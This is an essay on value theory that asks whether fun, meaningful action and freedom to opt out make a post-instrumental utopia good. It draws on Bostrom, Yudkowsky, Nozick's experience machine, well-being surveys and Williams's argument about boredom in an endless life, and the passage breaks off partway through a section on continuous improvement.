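# Fun, Meaning and Optionality as Standards for a Good Long-Run Future

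## What it means to list what a good future needs

Suppose that poverty, disease and war have ended and that machines do every task better than people can. Whether anything could still be wrong with this world is a question in the theory of value, the part of ethics about what makes lives and worlds good. Some writers think it might not be a good world, and they name three things it might lack: fun, lives in which people's actions have consequences that matter, and freedom from coercion together with the option to opt out.

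The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about life in utopia, described a puzzle about improvement in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). A single improvement is easy to judge, since the present world would clearly be better without childhood leukaemia. But after a great many improvements, the result stops looking attractive, even though it ought to look best of all if every step made things better. Bostrom compares this to plastic surgery that starts with a wart and never stops. Perhaps some of the steps removed a good along with a problem, as when getting rid of drudgery also gets rid of challenge. Bostrom tentatively suggests another explanation, that people's goals grow out of their present circumstances, so a very different life seems like somebody else's and doesn't appeal to them, whatever its merits. Anyone who wants to list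 what utopia lacks has to believe the first explanation in at least some cases. The second is a reason to distrust the feeling that something is missing.

An invented case will keep the discussion specific. Mara is forty-five and in perfect health. She lives in a pleasant town with her six-year-old daughter, Ines, and spends her days climbing, learning Portuguese and cooking for friends. Like everyone else, she has no job, and a machine could do anything she does better. If she asked, tiny robots would condition her muscles while she slept, and an edit to her brain would give her Portuguese by morning. An AI system runs the town competently and kindly, and it has never made her do anything. Nobody has yet had reason to find out whether it could, or whether she could leave if she wanted to.

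### Good in itself, good for someone, good for the world

Something is intrinsically good if it is good in itself, and instrumentally good if it is good for what it leads to. Money is the usual example of a purely instrumental good. Many things are good in both ways. Climbing keeps Mara fit, but she might have reason to climb even if it didn't. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed a rough test for intrinsic goodness, which is to imagine the thing existing quite alone and ask whether its existence would still be good.

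Mara's world is close to a real version of that test, since machines will deliver nearly every result that her activities might have produced. This is one reason Bostrom writes about such a remote condition. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, quotes his image of a "philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions reveal the basic components of people's values.

A person's well-being, meaning what is good for her, is also different from what makes a world good. A world's goodness may consist only of the well-being in it, or it may include things that benefit nobody in particular, such as a variety of cultures. The difference matters most for the claim about consequences. If Mara pulls a stranger out of a river, the world is better because the stranger lives, but a rescue drone would have improved it just as much. So the claim has to be that it is good for Mara, or a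 good feature of her life, that she was the one who did it.

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person and only pain is bad. The source of a pleasure matters only through the further pleasures and pains it leads to. If Mara enjoys her days, hedonists would say they are good for her, even if the enjoyment comes from a drug. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates any life one likes, is the best-known argument against this view. Bostrom values other goods besides pleasure, but he told Clearer Thinking that pleasure might be the most important single one, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could sample the pleasures a mature technology would offer.

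Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that what she wants actually happens, regardless of how she feels about it. If Mara wants Ines to need her, and Ines does not, then Mara's life is worse for that even if she never notices. No amount of wealth can satisfy every desire at once. In Bostrom's example, two billionaires each want the biggest yacht in the world. Technology could, however, change desires, which raises a problem for the theory. On its simplest version, an operation that left Mara wanting only what she already has would be as good for her as getting everything she wants now. Many versions therefore count only the desires she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly.

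Objective list theorists hold that several things, often including knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. They can easily name what Mara's contented life might lack. A long-standing objection to all such theories is that it is hard to explain why these things belong on the list and others do not.

### Utopias with problems and without

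Technological maturity is a condition in which nearly every physically possible technology is available. Bostrom has conjectured that civilisation will reach it. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* says that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not stop. If the conjecture were false, the ethical question would remain but be less pressing.

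Maturity matters here because it could bring about what Bostrom calls the post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, sets out Bostrom's progression through five kinds of utopia, of which this is the fourth. A governance and cultural utopia has good institutions and customs, for example on a feminist or Marxist model. In a post-scarcity utopia resources are abundant, but people must still work to put them to use. In a post-work utopia nobody has to work. In a post-instrumental utopia people don't have to do the remaining chores either. Smith illustrates these chores with Bill Gates, who doesn't need a wage but for now has to brush his own teeth and exercise to stay fit. In a plastic utopia, the fifth kind, people can reshape their bodies and minds as they like. Mara's world is post-instrumental. It also has the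 tools for a plastic utopia, but she has not altered her own mind.

Moving from a post-work to a post-instrumental society is the large step. People who lose their jobs still have exercise, study, hobbies and children, and Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to use leisure well could cope with that. He calls the loss of work "shallow redundancy" and, Hammerton reports, regards it as a relatively superficial problem. "Deep redundancy" sets in when leisure activities lose their practical point as well. Even parenting could be affected. *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson's article based on an interview with Bostrom, quotes a passage in which Bostrom suggests that parents at technological maturity might slightly harm their children by doing some of the parenting themselves.

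Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* draws the same contrast in terms of problems. Most utopian writers have described shallow utopias, in which scarcity, sickness and death continue but people handle them better, with a government that shares things out fairly and good free health care for everyone. In a deep utopia, those problems are gone. That leaves what Bostrom calls "the problem of utopia". Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia* quotes his definition: "the problem we will face after we have solved all the other problems".

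"No problems" is a slight exaggeration. Two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht still cannot both have it. A person may also want something done by a particular person. Parents want a drawing by their own child, for example, and a machine cannot satisfy that wish by drawing better.

### The three claims

Each of the three claims can be read in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, fun, meaning or optionality is good in itself. In the weak sense, it is a reliable sign or cause of other goods. "Strong" refers to the kind of value, not the amount, so one could consistently hold that fun is good in itself but matters very little. Each of the three makes a future better, other things equal, but a future that lacks one of them may still be good overall.

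Fun here means absorbed enjoyment of a novel or challenging activity, and the claim is that it makes a life better. On the strong reading, fun is good beyond the pleasure it brings, so a climber on a difficult rock face has something good that she would lack in an equally pleasant warm bath. A hedonist has to reject this because the pleasure is equal. On the weak reading, fun matters because people having it tend to be learning and spending time with others, and because boredom is often a sign that something else is wrong.

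The claim about consequences is that a life is better when the person's actions make a difference to something that matters. On the strong reading, it is good in itself that an outcome depended on her. On the weak reading, making a difference is good because of its effects, since people who do so tend to feel that their lives have a purpose, and others benefit. Mara's world is an especially hard case for this claim because machines there would have produced the same outcome, or a better one, without her.

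The claim about freedom is that people should be free from coercion and able to opt out of the arrangements they live under. A person can have one of these freedoms without the other. One government may never threaten Mara but rule everywhere, so that she has nowhere else to go, while another may bully its residents but let them leave. On the strong reading, both freedoms are good in themselves, even for someone who would have chosen the same life anyway. On the weak reading, freedom protects other goods, because rulers abuse power and often misjudge what people need, and because departures are evidence that a place is failing its people. Many liberals would accept both readings but still find them incomplete, because they regard coercion as a wrong done to the person, whatever it does to the value of the outcome.

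The choice of reading matters more in Mara's world than in the present one. A weak claim is empirical, and the evidence for it comes from people living in ordinary conditions. Today boredom and failure to learn tend to go together. In Mara's town a drug could remove the boredom and a brain edit could supply the learning, which would leave little support for the weak case for fun. The weak case for freedom seems stronger, because becoming more capable does not give a ruler better intentions.

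### Advice to authors, and a harder case

All three claims appear in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009). Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, posted it that January to summarize a longer series of essays, the Fun Theory Sequence. He left out the background theory and offered the rest as advice to the "would-be author or futurist" who wants to imagine a world where people might want to live.

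Several of the laws concern fun. Yudkowsky points out that making a video game easier does not always improve it, and he thinks the same is true of a life, where low-quality drudgery should be cleared away to make room for high-quality challenge. Life should also contain novelty, and cleverer people need more of it because they generalise faster from what they have already seen and so get bored sooner. He tells authors to picture a typical day for someone who has been in utopia for a while, because the good news of the first day makes it misleading. He warns against a life of disconnected episodes, such as one excellent video game after another, with nothing carried over. He also wants people to make their own destinies rather than be the pawns of more powerful beings. He suggests that one simple way to arrange this is a world with stable rules that are the same for everyone, so that if the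 rules are chosen well at the start, nobody has to steer individual lives.

He only partly supports the option to opt out. He argues that extra options do not always help people, and that an author should not assume they do simply because anyone "can always just say no". If Mara could call a machine to lift her to the top of the cliff, the climb might feel less real even if she never did.

Yudkowsky wrote these laws for people inventing fictional worlds, and a rule for good stories is not necessarily a rule for good lives. For example, the people living in a world may not want the conflict that readers want. Yudkowsky sometimes draws this distinction himself. He says that fiction cannot do without pain, but leaves open whether the real world should do without it. He also says that gods who overshadow the human characters are undesirable in fiction and "probably" in real life. Alexander is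 more willing to treat stories as evidence. He thinks a fair test of Bostrom's utopia is whether one could write about people there whose lives an outsider would recognise as happy and meaningful, and he is unsure that he could do it himself.

The laws also leave the choice between strong and weak readings mostly open, because the reasons Yudkowsky gives tend to be about what a world would be like to live in. The series behind them leans towards the strong reading. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* describes it as a theory of "transhuman values" and as part of the complexity of value thesis, roughly the view that no single simple principle captures what people care about. Yudkowsky does not claim that his list is complete (he mentions humour as an omission), and he leaves the reader to work out how one world could satisfy all the laws at once.

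Bostrom took up a harder version of the question in his book fifteen years later. Yudkowsky had advised authors to find their characters something to care about that was slightly less awful than an invading Dark Lord. Bostrom supposes that nothing of practical importance is left for anyone to do, and then works out which values would survive. Pleasure clearly would, and so would the appreciation of beauty and truth. Purpose is in doubt, and much of the book is about what might replace it. He wrote the book as a week of fictional lectures and defends no single thesis. Hammerton admires the exploration but objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh the different sources of value against one another, which we would need to know to decide whether great pleasure makes up for a loss of meaning.

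Bostrom says much less about freedom. He told Clearer Thinking that he set aside the problem of governance in the book, including how to stop some people from using AI to oppress others, so that he could consider what comes afterwards. That is a reasonable limit on the book's scope, but it excludes whatever would determine whether Mara can leave her town. Smith similarly complains that Bostrom mostly neglects class and so never settles whose utopia this would be.

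The book makes the dispute about fun and meaning more precise. Alexander explains that technology in a deep utopia could safely give anyone unending bliss and a feeling of deep meaning, so nobody would need to feel bored or useless. The remaining worry is that people could feel that their lives were full of joy and meaning and be mistaken. Mara feels fine, so only someone who accepts a strong reading of the claims about fun or consequences can have that worry about her.

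## Fun as a good in itself

If fun makes a life better in a way that pleasure alone does not, it must involve more than pleasure. The definition adds absorption in something new or difficult, such as an overhang that Mara has never climbed. Whether the overhang is hard depends on the rock and her abilities, so she could be wrong about it. A drug that gave her the same sensations while she lay in bed would therefore make her feel that she was having fun when she was not.

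Pleasure, contentment, interest, flow and play all resemble fun, but each can occur without it. Scratching an itch is a pleasure, though it is neither new nor difficult. Contentment is satisfaction with how things are, and a person can feel it while dozing in a chair. Interest is attention to something new or puzzling, and a patient may read about her own rare disease with great interest and no enjoyment. Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for complete absorption in a task that stretches a person's skill without exceeding it. People usually remember flow as enjoyable, but he thought they had no attention to spare for feeling happy at the time. A surgeon who spends six hours in flow during an emergency operation might never call it fun. Play is activity for its own sake, but two friends can sit down to chess just to play and still find the game tedious.

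Other writers define fun more narrowly or more broadly. For the game designer Raph Koster, it is "the act of mastering a problem mentally". In *Sorts of fun, sorts of kfun?*, he quotes a reviewer's complaint that the rest of the world doesn't use the word so narrowly. In *Fun in class, in sex?*, Koster (2008) considers two counterexamples: students who master the material in a badly taught class without enjoying it, and sex, which can be fun without any mastery. The definition used here excludes the first case because it requires enjoyment. It can include the second because it accepts novelty in place of challenge, although some sex will then count as pleasure and not as fun. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) use Yudkowsky's term "fun space" for all the non-boring activities open to a mind. This includes many quiet pleasures, but it makes fun relative to the mind, so a puzzle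 that absorbs a six-year-old may bore her mother.

### Play on philosophers' lists

Philosophers who put something like fun on a list of goods usually call it play. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), names seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. He holds that all seven are equally fundamental and that none is merely a means to another. He says play can be solitary or social, strenuous or relaxed, as long as people do it for its own sake. He thinks its value is self-evident to anyone who considers it, so he doesn't try to prove it and has little to say to someone who considers it and disagrees.

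Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities also includes play, which she describes in *Women and Human Development* (2000) as being able to laugh, play and enjoy recreation. A capability is a real opportunity, and she argues that governments should guarantee everyone a minimum of each. Someone who could take weekends off but never does still has the capability. Nussbaum therefore supports making fun available, which is a weaker position than holding that a life without it is worse. She also intends her list as a basis for political agreement among people with different ideas of a good life, not as an account of what is intrinsically good.

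Moritz Schlick, the leader of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, went much further in his 1927 essay *On the Meaning of Life*. Pollard (2021), in *Moritz Schlick on the value of play*, reconstructs his argument. Schlick defines work as any activity done solely for a purpose outside itself. Most work keeps people alive, and most of its products serve further work. But Schlick argues that survival has no value unless life has some content, and if that content is work, the reasoning is circular. Life therefore needs activities that carry their own purpose, which Schlick calls play. His main example is the artist, who takes pleasure in creating and produces lasting works half by accident.

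In Mara's town, machines achieve every outside purpose, so nobody needs to work in Schlick's sense. Bostrom treats this condition as a problem, but for Schlick it would remove the main obstacle to a good life. People would still have things to play at. According to *Moritz Schlick's Evolutionary Game Theory* (2023), Schlick thought that play takes what used to be a mere means and makes it enjoyable as an end. Mara's cooking is an example, since a machine could feed her friends instead.

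Pollard finds it unclear whether Schlick's play is a kind of activity or a state a person can enter while doing almost anything. She prefers the second reading and defends it with Csikszentmihalyi's example of Rico Medellin, a factory worker who repeats one operation almost six hundred times a day. The job allows 43 seconds per unit. Rico treats it as an athletic event, and after five years his best daily average is 28 seconds. He has fun on the definition used here, because he has found a real challenge in the task. The example shows a limit to the value of fun, since a person can have it in circumstances nobody should have to put up with. Pollard says that a culture that valued play should keep people out of jobs like Rico's as far as it can.

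Aristotle is the standard opponent of this tradition. He thought that people play in order to rest, and rest in order to be active again, so play could not be the purpose of life. He thought the purpose was leisure, which he associated with contemplation. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as play. Pollard notes that Aristotle allowed music to be either play or leisure, depending on why a person engages in it. Aristotle's "play" is closer to recreation after a tiring day than to what Schlick's artist does, since the artist is not resting.

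### Drudgery and difficulty

Yudkowsky's essays on fun begin with *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, which he posted on 17 December 2008. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, the essay starts from the premise that human values have no supernatural source, so no external authority can tell people that their future should not be fun. The remaining task is to work out what people would actually enjoy, which they often misjudge.

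*High Challenge*, which followed two days later, gives the argument behind Yudkowsky's advice to clear away drudgery and make room for challenge. He argues that effort is part of what players want from computer games, and that the same can be true of work, since a computer game is a kind of synthetic work. He starts from the familiar prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. Games take effort too, so somebody would write programs to help players who get stuck, though it would be simpler to make the games easier. If players wanted only gold and experience points, the best game would hand these over at once, and progress would end with people staring for ever at a screen that announces their victory, which hardly anyone wants.

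Yudkowsky does not say this about every goal. Someone who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should accept one from an alien for thirty dollars, because the patients' suffering matters far more than her enjoyment of the search. Curing cancer is good to have done, and once it is done there is nothing left to pursue. For the long run, he wants goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach, so the value of a life depends on how it unfolds as well as on the state it arrives at. His example is a race, where it matters that the other runners are real, that the runner could lose, that she relies on her own skill and will, and that someone is there to experience it.

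Yudkowsky's victory screen example is a good argument against ease, but a hedonist can accept it, because a game that lets players win without playing is dull and a hedonist would avoid it for that reason alone. To support the strong claim about fun, Yudkowsky would need an example in which the screen is just as enjoyable as the game and still worse for the player.

His view also needs to leave room for pleasures that involve no challenge. The post *Natural wireheadings*, written as a formal request to whoever designs utopia, asks that eating, dancing, scratching an itch and resting when tired remain available forever. Its author would consider any future without them a dystopia. The claim that fun is good conflicts with this request only if it means that nothing else is good.

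### Two lives with equal pleasure

The argument that fun has value beyond pleasure compares two lives:

1. Two lives can contain the same amounts of pleasure and pain, although one is full of challenge and novelty and the other has neither.
2. The life with challenge and novelty is better for the person who lives it.
3. If only pleasure and pain counted, lives with equal amounts of both would be equally good for the people who live them.
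4. Therefore something besides pleasure and pain counts.

The conclusion so far is only that hedonism is false. To conclude that fun is good in itself, one must add that the extra value comes from the enjoyed challenge and novelty, and not from something that accompanies them, such as knowledge, achievement or friendship. An achievement can seem valuable even if it was miserable from start to finish, so someone could accept all four steps and attribute the extra value to achievement.

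The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is hard to judge fairly. Someone who imagines forty years of warm baths will probably imagine getting bored, although the case rules this out. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* makes a similar mistake. It describes people who stimulate their brains to feel bliss for eternity, then warns that a future which leaves out other human values would probably be very unpleasant. If the bliss is real, that future cannot be unpleasant, though it could still be bad.

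Direct stimulation of the brain's reward system is the clearest case because it involves no activity. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their brains. Later research, much of it by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, separated wanting from liking, so compulsive pressing doesn't prove that the animal feels much pleasure. The philosophical thought experiment assumes that the pleasure is real. In *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether "blissing out" the pleasure centre could be the highest form of existence. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting pills that would be more fun than doing science. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible and said he would make sure never to take them.

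Not everyone reacts as he does. In the comments on *Natural wireheadings*, one reader imagines someone alone in the universe who has just completed a theory of everything and must choose between two buttons. Button A resets her mind to thirty seconds earlier and replays the bliss of discovery, over and over for five minutes. Button B shows five minutes of mildly amusing cat videos. Another commenter picks A without hesitation. He had looked for some complex ingredient in his enjoyment of hard problems and found only a few simple sensations, and he regards boredom as a defect he would gladly lose. The reader who invented the case feels that A is wrong but can't fully say why, and is only fairly sure of choosing B. The defender of A later withdraws his endorsement for now, because he realises he has been identifying with the part of his mind that picks the highest-scoring option and ignoring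 the part that does the scoring, which responds to things other than the score.

### The experience machine

In Nozick's better-known case, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), neuropsychologists can make a person think she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She chooses her experiences two years at a time, and once inside she does not know she is there. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. He argued that people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and that they want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not.

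The tank is an imperfect test of the claim about fun. The novel involves no real difficulty, because the program guarantees that she will finish it, so she gets only the feeling of fun. But she also loses her real friends and most of her true beliefs, and she might refuse the tank for those reasons alone. A different tank could simulate cliffs that are truly hard to climb and that she could fall off. That tank would give her plenty of fun but still cut her off from the rest of the world.

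Philosophers long took people's refusal to enter the experience machine as strong evidence against hedonism. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out the two steps in this argument: the vast majority of reasonable people reject the machine, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them intrinsically. Both steps can be tested empirically, and several surveys have cast doubt on them.

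Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In the Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a stranger apologises for a mix-up and explains that the person's whole life so far has been a computer program. The person must then choose whether to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each of three versions to 24 students. In one, the real life was in a maximum-security prison. In another, it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and in the third he didn't describe it.

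Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), compared Nozick's scenario with versions meant to remove distractions. In the last version, a stranger had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half more. People judged what would be best for him from then on, ignoring effects on others. Hindriks and Douven, in *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences and another that improves overall functioning.

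| Survey | Choice | Share favouring the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in the simulation, or go back to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay, or go back to an undescribed real life | 46% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay, or go back to being a rich artist | 50% |
| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Weijers (2014) | Best choice for the stranger | about 55% |
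| Hindriks and Douven | Nozick's original offer | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Pill that gives pleasant experiences | 53% |

As Nozick expected, most people surveyed were averse to his original offer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* puts the share at 84% in Weijers's survey and 71% in Hindriks and Douven's. In De Brigard's study, about half the students would have stayed in a simulation even when a rich and interesting real life was waiting, which is harder to explain by a love of reality. He explains this by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds aversion to risk as an explanation.

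Weijers's comparisons suggest that status quo bias explains less than half of the shift in favour of the machine. The share favouring it rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and the final one. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 of these points, asking about a stranger for 12, and neutralising the status quo for another 12. De Brigard's groups are also small. The results for the undescribed life and the rich artist's life differ by only one student, so his survey can't show that the attractions of Monaco made no difference. Choosing to stay in the simulation may also be rational rather than biased, since, as Basil Smith objected in 2011, a person who leaves loses everyone she loves.

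Hindriks and Douven read their results as partly supporting Nozick, because people's answers varied with how much each option would keep them in touch with reality. Another defence of Nozick is that trained philosophers would be less easily distracted by the details of the case. Even if that is true, their agreement would be weak evidence, because many of them learned the case as a refutation of hedonism.

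The surveys suggest that hedonism is more defensible than Nozick's readers supposed, but they provide little evidence about fun. All of them varied how real a life was, and none compared a challenging life with an easy one that was equally pleasant and real. A proper test would use something like the comparison that Weijers and Nicholls attribute to Eden Lin, in which two people have identical experiences but only one is in a machine. Nobody in that case has to leave a familiar life. However, preferring the real life requires giving up no pleasure, so even a faint concern for reality would be enough to decide the answer. The argument from two equally pleasant lives has the same weakness. At best, it shows that challenge has some value, but not whether it is worth giving up any pleasure for.

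### Who wants an interesting life?

Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate, in *A Psychologically Rich Life* (2022), provide some evidence on that trade-off. They describe a psychologically rich life as one full of varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world, and distinguish it from a happy life and a meaningful one. Oishi and colleagues had already asked people in nine countries (Angola, Germany, India, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) which of the three they would choose if they could have only one. Between 7% and 17% chose the psychologically rich life, depending on the country. The happy life was the most popular choice in every country, chosen by roughly half to 70% of people.

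The same researchers asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans to name their greatest regret and say how their lives would have gone without it. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. More people may therefore want a psychologically rich life than the forced choice suggests, since someone who puts happiness first can still want variety.

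A rich life differs from a fun one because it can include painful experiences. Oishi and Westgate count even a divorce or an earthquake towards richness if it changes how a person sees the world. This makes the people who chose a rich life more useful as evidence, because some of them seem willing to accept unhappiness for a more interesting life. But they are a minority, and a survey of what people want cannot show by itself that they are right to want it. We also can't tell from the survey how many of those who chose a happy life imagined it as a lot of fun.

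### The replies of hedonists and desire theorists

A hedonist can say that fun is one kind of pleasure, and a particularly reliable kind because new and difficult activities hold off boredom. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better in quality, namely those that people who have experienced both kinds prefer. This view comes close to giving fun a special status, but it is hard to reconcile with hedonism. If the better pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, the difference in quality is really one of quantity, and if they are better because they exercise a person's abilities, something besides pleasure has value.

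A better response for a hedonist is to explain why people feel that challenge matters in itself. Animals that enjoyed practising difficult skills would have survived more often, and parents and teachers praise effort because it is useful. Roger Crisp, in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), suggests that the value people see in accomplishment may have a similar origin. This explanation has some force in Mara's world, where effort is no longer useful and people might admire it only because it once was. But it doesn't refute the strong claim, because evolution also explains why people like pleasure.

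For a desire theorist, fun is good for people who want it, because they want it. This fits the surveys better than either rival, since people evidently differ in how much challenge they want. It also makes sense of Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill, since he wants to discover things and the pill would only make him feel as if he had. John Rawls claimed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. But he also imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and concluded that if this is truly the man's nature, counting grass is what is good for him.

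Two cases separate the three theories. In the first, a machine secretly adjusts the rock under Mara's fingers so that she can never fail, but she still believes her climbs are hard. She gets as much pleasure as she would from real climbs, so a hedonist must say she has lost nothing. A desire theorist and an objective list theorist can both say she has lost something, and they seem to be right. If she found out, she would be upset about the years of fake climbing as well as shocked by the news.

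In the second case, her neighbour Leo has tried climbing and languages, thought carefully, and wants only warm baths. He gets them, and enjoys his days exactly as much as Mara enjoys hers. Hedonists and desire theorists both have to say that the two lives are equally good, and only a list theorist can say that Leo's is worse. It is much harder to be confident of that here, because he isn't mistaken about anything and could start climbing tomorrow if he changed his mind. The argument for fun as something more than pleasure is therefore fairly good for people who want real challenge, but weak for people like Leo.

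## Whether fun can last in a very long life

With machines to look after her body, Mara could live for thousands of years. She likes real difficulty, and for now her town has plenty of it. But the supply of new cliffs and languages is limited, and each one she masters makes the next one easier. If fun needs novelty or challenge, she may run out of it before she dies.

### Williams's dilemma

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that a life without end would become unbearable for anyone. His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a sixteenth-century court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. By Williams's count she is 342 and stopped aging at 42. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character and make sense to her has already happened. Singing and silence have become the same to her, so she refuses another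 dose and dies, which someone with a truly endless life could not do.

Williams explains her condition by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A conditional desire takes it for granted that one will go on living. If Mara broke her arm she would want painkillers, but only on the assumption that she would be around to feel the arm. A categorical desire gives her a reason to go on living, as her wish to see Ines grow up does. Elina has no categorical desires left. Williams thinks that everyone would end up like her, and his argument is a dilemma:

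1. Over an endless life, Mara's character either stays much the same or keeps changing.
2. If it stays the same, only certain kinds of experience can engage her. In time she will have had them all, her categorical desires will run out, and she will be bored for good.
3. If it keeps changing, the later woman will care about other things, and her survival will not give Mara what she hoped for when she wanted to go on living.
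4. So an endless life offers Mara nothing that she now has reason to want.

The step about a changing character has a strict and a mild version. On the strict version, the later woman is a different person from Mara. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, take Williams to assume that a person stays the same only while she keeps a stable set of categorical desires, and they doubt that assumption. Childhood supports their doubt, since Mara wants almost nothing that she wanted at six, and she was still that child. On the mild version, the later woman is Mara, but Mara today has no reason to look forward to that later life.

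Yudkowsky suggests an answer to the mild version in *Continuous Improvement* (2009). He wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow, so he concludes by induction that he wants to live for ever. This doesn't require a desire that spans eternity. Mara may have little reason now to care about the year 50,000, but if each year she has reason to want the next few, she never reaches a year in which she has nothing to live for.

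The other possibility, a character that stays the same, threatens fun. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered this worry in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994) by separating pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who is afraid of heights might climb a mountain once, to prove that she can, and never want to do it again. But the desire for good food, sex, music and prayer comes back, especially if a person spaces them out. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved drinking water after sixty-two years. Williams had also asked for a life in which boredom would be unthinkable. Fischer objected, as Burley (2009) recounts, that nobody demands this of a life of ordinary length.

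Whether a very long life becomes boring also depends a lot on the person. Three hundred years seems too short for everyone to lose interest in everything, and Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite Connie Rosati's observation that some people find almost anything interesting. Even if Williams is right about Elina, he may be wrong about other people.

These are good replies to Williams, who asked whether an endless life could be worth living at all, but they do less to show that fun can last. Drinking a glass of water is neither new nor difficult, so Lamont's experience suggests only that pleasure can last. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin themselves say that a life made up of repeatable pleasures would leave out much of what people value.

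Their argument about projects is more useful here. They suspect that Williams and his followers picture life's possible projects as books in a large but finite library, which an immortal reader would eventually finish. But the library can keep growing. By the time she had read all the interesting novels, people would have written more. They make the same point about curing diseases, since new ones keep appearing. The disease example fails in Mara's town, where machines would do the curing, but the novel example still holds.

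Shelly Kagan, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin are answering, had anticipated the point about new books and pictures. He thinks that after someone had seen billions of great works of art, a picture she hadn't seen would no longer be new in a way that could engage her afresh. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that art gives people more than information, and that it would be bizarre to say someone had got everything there was to get out of friendship. That may be so, but fun depends on novelty or challenge, and Kagan is right that something can be unseen without being new in the way that matters here.

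### How learning uses up novelty

Yudkowsky tries to fill this gap in *Complex Novelty* (2008). Roughly, a problem is new to someone if it contains a lesson she hasn't learned. "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun," he writes. A first Rubik's Cube can teach her that some sequences of moves swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements can't be reached. A second scrambled cube may still be hard, but it won't bring the same shock of discovery. Even a four-dimensional cube would probably teach her little of comparable depth.

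How quickly a task becomes boring depends on how well a mind generalises. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would soon bore a person, because it carries less over from one task to the next. Cleverer beings don't necessarily have less fun available to them, though, because they can also enjoy problems that a chimpanzee can't understand at all, such as a Rubik's Cube. Problems are fun when they are neither trivial nor impossible, and as a mind improves, some become too easy to be fun while others come within reach. Learning has the same effect on a smaller scale, since someone who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics behind it.

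Yudkowsky thinks the gains far outweigh the losses. A mind of size N can represent something like 2^N problems. Only a tiny fraction would be fun, but he argues that even if the number of fun ones grew only as N^2, there would be more than anyone could use before moving on to a larger mind.

This leaves out how fast the larger mind works through the new challenges. If a mind twice as large has four times as many enjoyable problems and learns twice as fast, its supply lasts twice as long. If it learns eight times as fast, the supply lasts half as long. Yudkowsky gives no estimate of learning speed, so he has shown that greater intelligence opens new challenges, but not that they would last.

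Yudkowsky also considers whether deep insights might run out, leaving only trivia such as the product of 845 and 109. He offers the Busy Beaver problem as an analogy for why they might not. The problem is to find the most steps that a simple computer program of a given size can run and still eventually stop. For programs with one to four internal states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For five, the answer is 47,176,870. No single program can work out all the answers, so there seems to be no last insight after which the rest is routine. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive. One of his readers objected that endless new lessons may not all be worth learning, since solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem may be no better than carving another table leg.

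### Demanding that every year be better

Some people would want life to keep improving as well as stay novel. *Continuous Improvement* is about how long that improvement could go on. If each year of Mara's life must be 1% richer than the year before, then after t years her life must be 1.01^t times as rich as in the first year. If each year instead adds a fixed 1% of the first year's richness, the multiple is 1 + 0.01t.

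| Years from now | Each year 1% richer than the last | Each year adds 1% of the first year's level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 times | 2 times |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 times | 11 times |
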